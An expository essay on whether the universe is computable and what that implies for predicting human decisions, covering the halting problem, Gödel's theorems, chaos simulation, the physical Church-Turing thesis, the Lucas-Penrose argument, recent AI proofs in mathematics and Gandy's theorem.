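# Whether the universe is computable, and what that means for predicting human decisions

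## What computable, deterministic and predictable mean

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies what a computer program can and cannot work out. Since the 1960s, physicists, logicians and philosophers have asked whether these limits apply to nature, that is, whether a program with unlimited time and memory could reproduce everything that the laws of physics produce. Brains are physical, so a program that could reproduce any physical process could reproduce a person making a decision. That alone would not make the decision predictable, because computability and predictability are different properties. For the same reason, the existence of physical processes that no program can reproduce would not by itself show that people are even partly unpredictable.

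In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace combined the three ideas when he imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of every object, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. For this being, later called Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Laplace assumed determinism, which means that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. He also assumed that the later states can be calculated from the earlier one, which is a claim about computability. Finally, he suggested that someone could foretell them, which is a claim about predictability and depends on the information, time and physical means that the predictor has.

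The computer scientist John Longley (2006), in *On the calculating power of Laplace’s demon*, asks what data the demon receives and what analysis it can carry out. A theory is deterministic in his "metaphysical" sense if each initial state belongs to exactly one history that obeys the laws, whether or not anyone could find out which. It is deterministic in his "computational" sense if some computable operation takes the initial state and a time and yields the state at that time. Computational determinism implies metaphysical determinism, but not the reverse. Longley quotes the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose: "Computability is a different question from determinism". Following Bertrand Russell, Longley applies "deterministic" to theories rather than to the universe itself. If a complete list of everything that ever happens counts as a theory, then every universe has a deterministic theory,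 and calling a universe deterministic is meaningless.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

We need an exact definition of calculation to ask whether the demon's calculation is possible. Alan Turing published one in 1936. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1. At the start, the input occupies only a finite stretch of the tape. At any moment, the machine is in one of a finite number of internal states and reads one square. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed list of instructions specifies which symbol the machine writes on the square, which way it moves, which state it enters next and whether it stops.

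A universal Turing machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. Turing gave every machine a number, and if a universal machine is given a machine's number followed by an input, it produces whatever that machine would have produced. Penrose (1990), in a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, puts the number of one universal machine at about 7 × 10<sup>1654</sup>. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with a limited tape.

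Around the same time, Alonzo Church, Stephen Kleene and Emil Post proposed definitions of calculation that looked quite unlike Turing's, but all of them turned out to cover the same functions. That agreement is a large part of the case for the Church-Turing thesis. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) are careful to state the thesis in its original form: a Turing machine can work out anything that an idealised human clerk could work out by rote.

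A number is computable if some Turing machine can produce it to any desired accuracy. Zenil (2012) points out in *Introducing the Computable Universe* that π is computable, although its digits look random by all current statistical tests. Looking random therefore doesn't show that a number is uncomputable. Still, most real numbers are uncomputable, because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, and no such list can contain every real number.

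Turing also proved that no machine can answer certain well-defined questions. The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose that some program H could do this without error. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it runs on its own text. D loops for ever if p would stop, and stops if p would run for ever. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if H predicted that it would run for ever, and runs for ever if H predicted that it would stop. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

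No single method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and logicians call a class of questions undecidable when no one method answers them all. Penrose warns against concluding from this, as people often do, that there are particular programs whose fate nobody could ever settle. For any single program, one of two trivial programs gives the right answer, the one that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no", though the proof does not show which. Running a program for long enough will show that it stops, if it does, but no amount of waiting will show that it never stops.

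### Gödel's two theorems

Kurt Gödel found a related limit on proof five years before Turing's paper. His two incompleteness theorems concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules of proof that a program can check. The system must be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, and it must contain a modest amount of whole-number arithmetic. The first theorem states that any such system leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved. Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, but J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency is enough. The second theorem states that no such system can prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency.

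The theorem needs all of its conditions. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is too weak for the theorem to apply, and a complete system for it exists. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would also give a complete system, but no program could recognise the axioms.

The halting problem gives a short proof of Gödel's first theorem for sound systems, in which everything provable is true. Suppose that a sound system could prove or disprove every statement of the form "this program never stops". A machine could then solve the halting problem by generating the system's proofs one after another until it reached a proof of the statement or of its negation. No machine can solve the halting problem, so at least one program runs for ever without the system being able to prove that it does. Ordinary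 mathematical statements can take this form. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which amounts to the claim that a program searching for a counterexample will never stop. He also uses Gödel's theorems to argue that human understanding is not computation, but this argument is much disputed.

### A universe that no program can follow

Penrose's book contains a toy universe that is both deterministic and uncomputable. klen, a reader of the book, restates its rule in *Computability in Classical Physics*, a thread on a physics forum. The whole state of the universe is a pair of whole numbers (m, n). The next state depends on whether a universal Turing machine U stops when given m as its input. It is (m + 1, n) if U stops and (n + 1, m) if U never stops.

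Suppose U stops on 0, 1, 2 and 4 and runs for ever on 3. The history starts at (0, 0) and goes to (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). The other half of the rule then applies, and the state jumps to (1, 3), followed by (2, 3), (3, 3), (4, 3) and (5, 3). Every whole number eventually appears in the first position, and from 1 onwards the step after its first appearance shows whether U stops on it. A program that printed this history would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Yet chance plays no part in the history, because U either stops on a given number or does not.

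The initial state and the law of this universe can be written in a line or two, but a demon with only the powers of a Turing machine could not work out the whole future from them. It would need to be an oracle machine, which is a Turing machine with an extra device that answers questions no Turing machine can answer. Uncomputability rules out a method that predicts every step, but many particular steps can still be predicted. For example, an inhabitant with a computer could run U on 4, see it stop and correctly forecast the next step.

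Nobody proposes that nature works like this. The toy universe has to determine, in a single tick, whether a calculation will ever end or run forever, and no known mechanism does this. The example shows only that, logically, a theory can be deterministic even if no program can reproduce it.

### Chaos and the doubling map

Chaotic systems pose a different problem. The doubling map, for example, takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and keeps the fractional part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, each step moves the digits one place to the left and deletes the digit that crosses the point.

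The rule is fully deterministic, but a gap between two starting values doubles at every step. Thirty doublings multiply the gap by 2<sup>30</sup>, or about 1.07 billion, so if a measurement of the start is off by one part in a billion, the error fills the whole range after about 30 steps and the forecast is worthless. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, and a forecast of 1,000 steps would require knowing the start to about 300 decimal places.

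The map is still computable. To give the state after t steps to k binary places, a program needs the first t + k places of the starting value, whose digits it then shifts. The memory required grows by one digit per step, but a Turing machine has unlimited memory. Penrose likewise expects chaotic systems to be computable in principle, and considers the difficulty of calculating them practical.

Ordinary computers nonetheless get the doubling map badly wrong. They usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits, 23 of them after the leading digit in the common single-precision format. *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Boghosian, Coveney and Wang, 2019) explains that the map uses up one of these digits at each step, leaving only zero after 23 steps. Double precision, with 52 digits, only delays this. The true map takes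 1/3 to 2/3 and back forever. But the binary expansion of 1/3 never ends, so the computer stores a slightly different number, which the true map does take to zero. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2004) had already reported the same failure in this map and some closely related ones.

When the multiplier is not 2, the errors can be harder to spot. With a multiplier of 4/3, Boghosian and colleagues found errors of up to 14% in long-run averages, even though the output looked reasonable. Peter Coveney, one of the three researchers, told Tufts Now (2019) that the behaviour of chaotic systems is "richer than any digital computer can capture". In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, the science writer Roger Highfield (2026) builds on this point to doubt that digital machines could reproduce a mind.

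The result is not evidence that chaos is uncomputable. The fault appears at every fixed number of digits, however large, but a program doesn't have to fix the number. It can store 1/3 as the pair (1, 3), double the numerator at each step, subtract the denominator whenever the numerator reaches or exceeds it, and keep alternating between 1/3 and 2/3 without any error. For a starting value such as π − 3, it can calculate as many digits as the length of the run requires. The result is still a serious warning to anyone who simulates turbulence or molecules on standard hardware.

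Penrose has a different reservation. A simulation of a chaotic system produces a history that could have happened, which is enough for a film or a study of typical behaviour. A weather forecaster needs the history that will happen, and Penrose doubts that approximations suffice for that. He is right about the forecaster, but the limit is one of predictability. The forecaster lacks measurements of today's weather to enough decimal places, and no program can supply the unmeasured digits. The limit would not apply to Laplace's demon, who knows all the digits.

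A system can be hard to predict even when no data are missing. Zenil cites rule 30, a program that updates a row of black and white cells by a simple rule. The starting row and the rule can both be known exactly, but later rows are still very hard to work out without running the program. A predictor who can only run the system at its own speed can't know the outcome before it happens.

### Chance with computable odds

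Even a demon with unlimited data and an oracle could not predict the toss of an ideal fair coin, because the prior state of the world and the laws of nature leave both outcomes open. It is doubtful that this is true of a real coin, which follows Newton's laws closely. An atom with an even chance of decaying within the hour is a better candidate. The ideal coin's probabilities are still easy to compute, since any particular sequence of n tosses has probability 1/2<sup>n</sup>.

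Whether the coin counts as computable therefore depends on what the program has to produce. A program can print the odds but not the outcomes. There are far more endless sequences of heads and tails than there are programs, and with probability one the coin produces a sequence that no program generates. Even so, the total of many indeterministic events can be very predictable. Nobody can predict a single toss with better than 50% accuracy, but in a million tosses the number of heads falls between 499,000 and 501,000 about 95% of the time.

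Standard quantum mechanics is only partly deterministic. Schrödinger's equation, which governs an undisturbed system, is deterministic, but for a measurement the theory gives only the probability of each result. Penrose notes that even someone who solved the equation perfectly could not predict which result will occur. Tests of Bell's theorem bear on whether these probabilities are fundamental or arise from facts that nobody has measured.

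### The physical Church-Turing thesis

The physical Church-Turing thesis extends the thesis about clerks to nature. It is the hypothesis that physics allows nothing beyond what Turing machines can compute. The name is a little misleading, since neither Church nor Turing proposed it, and it covers several claims of different strength. *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (Piccinini, 2011) distinguishes a modest version from a bold one, and *Zuse's thesis, Gandy's thesis, and Penrose's thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) adds a third, "super-bold" version.

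The modest thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical computing device can. The bold thesis holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system, not just computing devices, to any desired accuracy. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version of the bold thesis in 1985. The super-bold thesis holds that a Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, including questions about its behaviour over unlimited time, such as whether the solar system is stable or whether some motion will ever repeat.

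The super-bold thesis implies the bold one, which implies the modest one, but neither implication holds in reverse. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory is consistent with the bold thesis, because a Turing machine can simulate each step it takes. It would violate the super-bold thesis, because no program can determine in general whether such a computer will ever stop. The toy universe would refute the bold thesis. If its inhabitants could also set m to any value and observe the next step, they could solve the halting problem, which would refute the modest thesis too.

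Copeland and Shagrir point out that a system able to produce random digits without end would refute the super-bold thesis, since no program can produce those digits. Defenders can retreat to a probabilistic version, which requires a program to compute only the probabilities of the outcomes. The phrase "to any accuracy asked for" is a similar concession, needed because, as Deutsch saw, continuous classical systems take uncomputable real numbers as values, so a Turing machine cannot simulate them perfectly.

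The bold thesis is the most relevant to predicting human decisions, because a brain is a physical system whether or not it is a computer. It covers the question of what a woman will do when an offer arrives on Tuesday, given the state of her brain and surroundings. Whether she will ever move back to Leeds is a different kind of question, like whether the solar system is stable, because it has no deadline if we imagine an idealised person who might live for ever.

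Nobody knows whether any of the three is true. Copeland and colleagues know of no empirical evidence against the bold thesis, but still regard it as an open empirical hypothesis. The best-known proof in its favour covers a limited class of systems. Robin Gandy showed in 1980 that a mechanism is Turing-computable if its parts have a minimum size, no influence travels faster than light, and each part's next state depends only on its immediate neighbourhood and the state just before. He excluded analogue machines, and current physics describes the world largely in continuous quantities, so the proof does not extend to nature as a whole.

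Quantum computers are consistent with the modest thesis, because a Turing machine can simulate them. Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, and Penrose, who would welcome uncomputable physics, concedes that such machines perform no uncomputable operations. The state of n quantum bits is a list of 2<sup>n</sup> complex numbers, and each step of the computation changes the list by a fixed rule. A Turing machine can apply that rule to any required accuracy, provided that the numbers in the rule are computable. For 300 quantum bits the list has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but the simulation still counts as computable because the definition sets no limit on time or memory.

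Quantum and ordinary computers differ in speed. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm finds the prime factors of a number much faster than the best method known for ordinary computers, and the time it takes grows only moderately with the number of digits. Copeland and Shagrir therefore treat it as a possible counterexample to a separate thesis, that ordinary computers can imitate any reasonable machine without a drastic loss of speed. That thesis also matters for predicting decisions, because a forecast is useful only if it arrives before the decision is made.

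## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not computers

If the bold thesis is true, a Turing machine can simulate any brain, including a mathematician's. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can do everything a mathematician's mind can do. Roger Penrose developed the argument further and concluded that physics must contain uncomputable processes and that the brain uses them. Most logicians think the argument fails, though they disagree about which step is wrong.

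Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to defend free will. He wrote that if the mind is a mechanism, its wiring and its input determine its response, which "could, granted sufficient time, be calculated". He considered this perhaps the most compelling argument against human freedom, and he thought that the theorem refuted it. But the theorem could at most show that the response cannot be calculated. The response could still be determined, because a mind could be like Penrose's toy universe, which is deterministic although no program can simulate it.

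### The argument in Lucas and Penrose

Lucas's argument runs as follows.

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has only finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions. Anyone with enough paper and patience can write these down as rules and axioms.
2. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are therefore the theorems of a formal system.
3. If this system is consistent and contains addition and multiplication, Gödel's procedure yields a statement that amounts to "this statement is unprovable in the system". The system cannot prove this statement, called its Gödel sentence, so the machine cannot produce it as true.
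4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot. The same holds for every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding randomness does not help the machine. Lucas considers a machine that selects at random between permitted operations, for instance by counting how many radium atoms have decayed in the past half-minute. Whichever operations it selects, it still produces only theorems of the same system.

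A defender of mechanism could add the missing Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. The defender could also build in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. Such a rule has a finite description, so the machine that follows it still corresponds to a formal system, and that system has a Gödel sentence too. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the defender must first name one definite machine and Lucas must then find one thing it cannot do. He grants that the machine may be better than people at nearly everything else.

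Turing's theorem on the halting problem is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. Looking back on the argument in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that he preferred Gödel's theorem because it also raises the question of truth, since a person can recognise that the sentence the system cannot prove is true.

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose considers an objection to his version of the argument, that a mathematician might run on a program so complicated that nobody could recognise it or check that it yields only truths. He answers that mathematicians accept a proof because they can reduce it to simple, obvious steps, not because obscure rules endorse it. This does not rule out such a program, because a program nobody understands can still produce clear proofs. A student can check every line of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without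 knowing anything about what her neurons are doing.

A real mathematician asserts only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and some program prints exactly that list, so Gödel's theorem cannot show that any actual person's output is uncomputable. Lucas and Penrose must therefore be arguing about what an idealised mathematician could establish, given unlimited time and making no mistakes. Even if they are right about the idealised mathematician, a program might still reproduce everything that real people ever say or do.

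### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable arithmetical problems, meaning ones that no proof accessible to humans could settle. He allowed that both might be true.

Suppose that everything an idealised mathematician could ever prove is true, and that some machine generates exactly these statements. By Gödel's first theorem, there is an arithmetical statement that the machine neither proves nor disproves. The mathematician cannot settle it either, because the machine generates everything the mathematician can prove, so the problem is absolutely unsolvable. It may look as simple as whether a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers. If no machine generates exactly these statements,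 then the mind surpasses every machine.

Gödel favoured the first alternative because he did not believe that people could pose questions that human reason could never answer, but he did not think his theorems proved it. According to the philosopher Hao Wang, who recorded his views, Gödel accepted that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, though they could not prove that it was equivalent or that it produced only truths. To get from Gödel's disjunction to Lucas's conclusion, one has to rule out absolutely unsolvable problems. The claim that a person can always see that the Gödel sentence is true is meant to rule them out.

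### Whether we can know that a system is sound

Gödel's theorem shows only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove that conditional statement itself. The person therefore outdoes the machine only if she also knows that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, and Lucas attributes a similar one to the logician Hartley Rogers.

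Few mathematicians doubt that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. It is harder to be sure of this for a system that reproduces everything a human brain could prove, because its rules might fill a library and a contradiction might lie anywhere in them. Even short, natural axioms can be inconsistent, as Lucas acknowledges. Early set theory seemed to be common sense until it led to a contradiction.

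Lucas replies that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency within the system, and that people can still argue for consistency informally from outside it. He adds that people must assume they are consistent in order to think at all, and that they can resolve to remove any contradiction they find. These points may justify people in trusting themselves, but Lucas's argument requires them to know that a particular machine is consistent. He can appeal to his opponent's claim that the machine is a model of Lucas, which commits the opponent to granting that the machine is consistent if Lucas is. But Lucas's conclusion that the Gödel sentence is true then depends on the assumption that the machine models him, and a computer given the same assumption could draw the same conclusion.

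Penrose returned to the subject in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), where he argues that no "knowably sound" system can capture human mathematical reasoning. The philosopher David Chalmers agrees in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), because if we are a sound formal system F, then F cannot prove its own soundness, and neither can we. He also grants that human reasoning is fundamentally sound, even though people make mistakes. But he rejects Penrose's further claim that if we are a sound system, we must be able to tell that the system is sound.

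We might try to learn which formal system F we are and then infer that F is sound because we are. Chalmers points out that introspection does not reveal which system we are. Neuroscience might, but a person who relies on brain scans is using evidence from outside F. Given the same evidence, F could, without contradiction, also conclude that F is consistent, because Gödel's theorem limits only what F can establish with its own resources.

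Penrose thinks we could tell whether F is sound by looking at it. We would find its axioms obviously true, since they are ours, and we would hardly rely on rules of inference we consider dubious. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a brain might take in a statement, run a vast calculation and print "yes" or "no", without looking like a list of axioms. A theorem by the logician William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms and rules gives the same results, but one of those rules may be as complicated as the whole simulation. People could then reason soundly by rules they cannot check.

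In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) restate, in terms of AI systems, what Gödel's reasoning does establish. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is accurate. Suppose a system A judges whether programs stop. As in Turing's proof about the halting problem, a programmer can write a program that does the opposite of what A says about it, and stops if A answers "don't know". An accurate A has to answer "don't know", so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program stops, but an accurate A can never give that answer.

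Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that an accurate and trusted system must fail on some problems that people can easily and provably solve. They do not claim that this separates humans from every AI system, and it doesn't, because a second computer that assumes the system is accurate can give the same short proof that people give. If the system is inaccurate, that proof fails because it rests on a false premise.

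### Machines that make mistakes

Turing had answered this kind of argument before Lucas published it. In a 1947 lecture he observed that the theorems concern machines that never make mistakes, and do not limit the intelligence of a machine that can make them. In 1950 he added that people often give wrong answers too, and that beating one machine is not the same as beating all machines at once. Lucas replies that he need not beat them all at once, because a mechanical model of the mind has to be one particular machine.

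Lucas responds at greater length to Putnam's suggestion, made to him in conversation, that people are inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, so the argument, which depends on a statement the machine cannot prove, would not apply. Lucas answers that human contradictions are mistakes, which people give up when they notice them, and that people are not willing to assert just anything. He also considers a machine that hides its inconsistency by a fixed rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He dismisses it as irrational because it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely for convenience.

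He is probably right that people do not resemble an inconsistent formal system. But he concludes too quickly that a fallible machine that corrects itself is still subject to Gödel's results. Imagine a program that provisionally labels other programs by whether they ever stop. It starts by labeling them all as never stopping. It then runs them all, a few steps at a time, and changes the label of any program that stops. Each label changes at most once, and the final labels are all correct. Nobody can use this program to solve the halting problem, because it never indicates that a label is final.

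No formal system has exactly these final verdicts as its theorems, since a machine could then solve the halting problem by listing the theorems. Lucas's argument assumes that whatever a machine accepts as true is a theorem of some formal system, but this assumption can fail for a machine that can take back what it has said. More elaborate versions of Gödel's construction do apply to such machines, but they yield more complicated statements, and a person would have to know that everything the machine finally settles on is correct to be sure that these statements are true. Lucas says that mathematicians try out axioms and abandon the ones that lead to contradictions, which sounds more like the self-correcting program than like a fixed set of axioms.

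### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which does not require anyone to inspect a system and see that it is sound. Let F be a formal system, and let "I am F" mean that F contains every method of proof accessible to humans. In simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
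3. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just proved that, if I am F, this sentence is true. F contains all my methods of proof, so F can prove it too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ can prove the sentence itself.
5. F′ both can and cannot prove the sentence, which is impossible. So I am not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument and thought most commentators had overlooked it. On his reading, it assumes that the mathematician knows she is F, so it would show only that nobody could ever find out which system she is. That would still be a serious problem for the view that minds are computers. Penrose (1996), replying to nine critics, says it is enough to suppose "I am F" without knowing it. He concludes that the argument excludes every system that people could come to know and to which Gödel's procedure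 applies.

Chalmers blames the premise that we know that we are sound, and he argues that this premise leads to a contradiction by itself. The idea came from the computer scientist Daryl McCullough and adapts a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where believing means being able to assert with complete certainty. Chalmers makes four assumptions about the reasoner:

- if it can assert A, it can assert B(A);
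- it knows that it draws simple logical consequences, so that B(A) and B(A → C) give B(C);
- it knows that B(A) implies B(B(A));
- it asserts that it does not believe any contradiction.

Gödel's construction gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "I do not believe G". If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it does not believe G. By the third assumption, it would also believe that it does believe G, so it would believe a contradiction. The reasoner can follow this argument and is certain that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe G. This conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner asserts G and thus believes it, which contradicts the conclusion.

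This derivation does not require the reasoner to be a computer. Chalmers therefore concludes that even a mathematician who is not any kind of machine cannot be completely certain of her own soundness, though she may well be sound. Penrose instead concludes from his own contradiction that the mathematician cannot be a formal system.

Penrose replies that the contradiction comes from letting the reasoner make assertions about anything. He limits its assertions to what he calls P-sentences, which are claims that a particular computation never stops. He then imagines a believer that asserts a P-sentence if and only if it is true, and that can privately recognise that it asserts only truths. Chalmers's sentence G, applied to this believer, is not a P-sentence, so the believer never has to assert it and no contradiction arises.

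This works because the imagined believer is an oracle machine. If the reasoner is a program, "this program never asserts G" means that a particular computation, a search through the program's assertions for G, never stops. That makes it a P-sentence, so the contradiction returns. Penrose could welcome this result, because it means that a computable reasoner cannot be certain of its own soundness even about P-sentences. If humans have that certainty, they are not computable. A defender of computation, however, need only deny that humans have it. Mathematicians have excellent reasons to trust their methods, but a program could have the same reasons and feel just as confident.

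The argument's use of truth and knowledge is also suspect. When the mathematician says that her methods are sound, she means that everything she can prove is true, including statements about truth and provability. Unrestricted talk of this kind produces paradoxes. One example is the sentence "nobody can know this sentence". If somebody could know it, it would be true, and then nobody could know it. So nobody can know it. But we have just proved that, so we seem to know it.

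The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, holds that Penrose seems to need unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make his premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either block a step of the argument or bring in assumptions that a mechanist can reject. The logician Peter Koellner reached a similar result in two 2018 papers. Under consistent rules for truth and knowability, he could derive Gödel's disjunction, but Lucas's and Penrose's arguments for its first half failed.

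Penrose's restriction to P-sentences is partly meant to avoid such paradoxes. The logician Solomon Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, had complained that the book sometimes uses "sound" only about P-sentences and sometimes more widely. Penrose admitted this and said that the narrow sense is enough. However, "I am F" is not a P-sentence, and the mathematician still has to reason from it to the soundness of F. Penrose acknowledges the worry about using such a statement in a formal system and refers readers to his book. Feferman also found a technical error, which Penrose corrected in later printings. Both say that it leaves the main argument of that chapter unchanged.

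### Oracle machines

Penrose wants to use Gödel's theorem to argue for new physics, so it matters how uncomputable that physics would have to be. In 1998 the philosopher Jack Copeland objected that the argument, if it works, also rules out oracle machines. Suppose the brain contained a device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs. The device could not solve the halting problem for programs that consult it, and Gödel's procedure gives a sentence that a sound reasoner equipped with the device cannot prove. If a person can see the truth of every Gödel sentence, she can see the truth of this one, so she is not that kind of reasoner either. The same objection applies to a stronger oracle, because programs that consult it also have a halting problem that it cannot solve.

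Penrose accepted in *Shadows of the Mind* that the reasoning extends to oracle machines, and in 1996 he applied his second argument to systems that need not be computational. But an argument that excluded every oracle machine would count against any definite account of the mind, including one based on Penrose's own physics. Whatever statements an idealised mathematician could establish, some oracle machine produces exactly those statements, because its oracle can contain the list. Excluding every oracle machine would therefore show that no such list exists.

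One possible reply is to read Penrose's conclusion strictly, as excluding only systems that people could come to know. A brain could then be an oracle machine whose oracle nobody can specify. But it could also be a computer running a program that nobody can recognise as the brain's own.

*Shadows of the Mind* tries to close this gap by imagining robot mathematicians. Their finished programs might be too complicated to understand, but their builders would know the procedures the robots used to learn. The builders could still know those procedures without knowing that everything the robots learned is true.

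Penrose later suggested that the mind might resemble a "cautious oracle", which always answers truthfully but sometimes declines to answer. This idea runs into the same problem. If the oracle replaces A in Panigrahy and Sharan's program, it has to decline to answer to remain truthful, and anyone who trusts it knows that the program stops.

Physics might still support Penrose's claim that the universe is partly uncomputable, even though Gödel's theorem does not.

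### Machine mathematics in 2026

The results of 2026 have refuted many people's expectation that original mathematics would remain beyond computers. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal model at OpenAI settled the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers.

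The amount of human guidance varied. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, while Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

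None of this contradicts Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in many parts of arithmetic and thought that a machine could simulate any given piece of intelligent behaviour. His claim concerns only the Gödel sentence of the machine's own system. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis lies within a known formal system. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The hypothesis can be restated as the claim that a certain program never stops, so until November it was a possible example of one of Gödel's absolutely unsolvable problems. The proof rules it out as an example but doesn't settle whether other problems are absolutely unsolvable.

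If Lean is consistent, Gödel's second theorem prevents it from proving its own consistency. Two of the programs that checked the proof therefore come with a separate formal proof that they never accept a false proof. That separate proof relies on set theory, and someone who doubts set theory would need further assumptions to justify it. Lucas thought only minds could step outside a system in this way, but here the result of the step is a formal proof that a machine can check.

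In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) argues that Penrose was wrong to think Gödel's theorem and self-reference would defeat any attempt at AI. He points out that developers did not have to build any self-reference into language models. The models learned to discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem as they learned to discuss everything else, by training on text. This is good evidence that a computer can hold an intelligent conversation about its own limits. It leaves open whether a knowably sound system could capture all of human mathematics, because the models are not knowably sound. Their developers can read every number in the program, but nobody can show that a model asserts only truths, and models often assert falsehoods. Lucas's argument needs a system that is known to be consistent, so knowing a program in full is not enough to apply it.

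A defender of Penrose might reply that the models produce proofs without understanding them. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not. That is a fair complaint about a proof whose written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Gödel's theorem is about which statements a system can prove, not what readers gain from the proofs.

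Aaronson leaves open whether the models are conscious and whether consciousness depends on exotic physics. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for some uncomputable ability as one of 14 challenges to the idea of conscious digital machines. Chalmers distinguishes what it takes to simulate a brain's physical activity from what it takes to produce awareness. Predicting a decision requires only the simulation, so a program that could reproduce everything a person's brain does would give the right forecast whether or not it was aware.

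## Whether known physics permits uncomputable processes

Robin Gandy's 1980 theorem is the best general argument that physical processes, including those in brains, are computable. It applies to machines made of separate parts that change in steps. It does not cover the two best-known proposals for uncomputable physics, which are a wave whose later shape no program can calculate and a computer orbiting a rotating black hole.

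### Gandy's theorem

Turing had analysed what a human clerk can calculate by writing one symbol at a time. Gandy wanted to cover machines in which any number of parts can change at once. He considered only deterministic machines that go from one state to the next in separate steps. Copeland and colleagues illustrate his four principles for such machines with the Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each either on or off.

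1. A set of possible states, and a rule that gives the next state from the present one, describe the machine completely.
2. The parts of a state may have parts of their own, but each machine has a fixed limit on how complex this structure gets. A Game of Life grid can be any size, but it is never more than a list of cells.
3. A limited number of types of basic part is enough to build every state.
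4. What happens to each part in one step depends only on a neighbourhood of limited size. In the Game of Life, this is the cell and the eight cells around it.

Gandy considered the fourth principle the most important. He based it on the physical assumptions that parts have a minimum size and that no influence travels faster than light. Suppose a machine takes one step every nanosecond and each part fills at least a cubic millimetre. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so nothing farther away than that can affect a given part during a single step. A sphere of that radius has room for at most about 110 million parts.

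A machine that satisfies all four principles is computable. Each neighbourhood contains a limited number of parts of a limited number of types, so there are finitely many kinds of neighbourhood, and a finite table can list what happens in each. A program can store the current state, look up every neighbourhood in the table, combine the results into the next state, and repeat. The machine may change a million parts at once while the program updates them one by one, but this affects only the speed. Gandy's proof is harder than this sketch because he allowed many parts to act on the same region at once.

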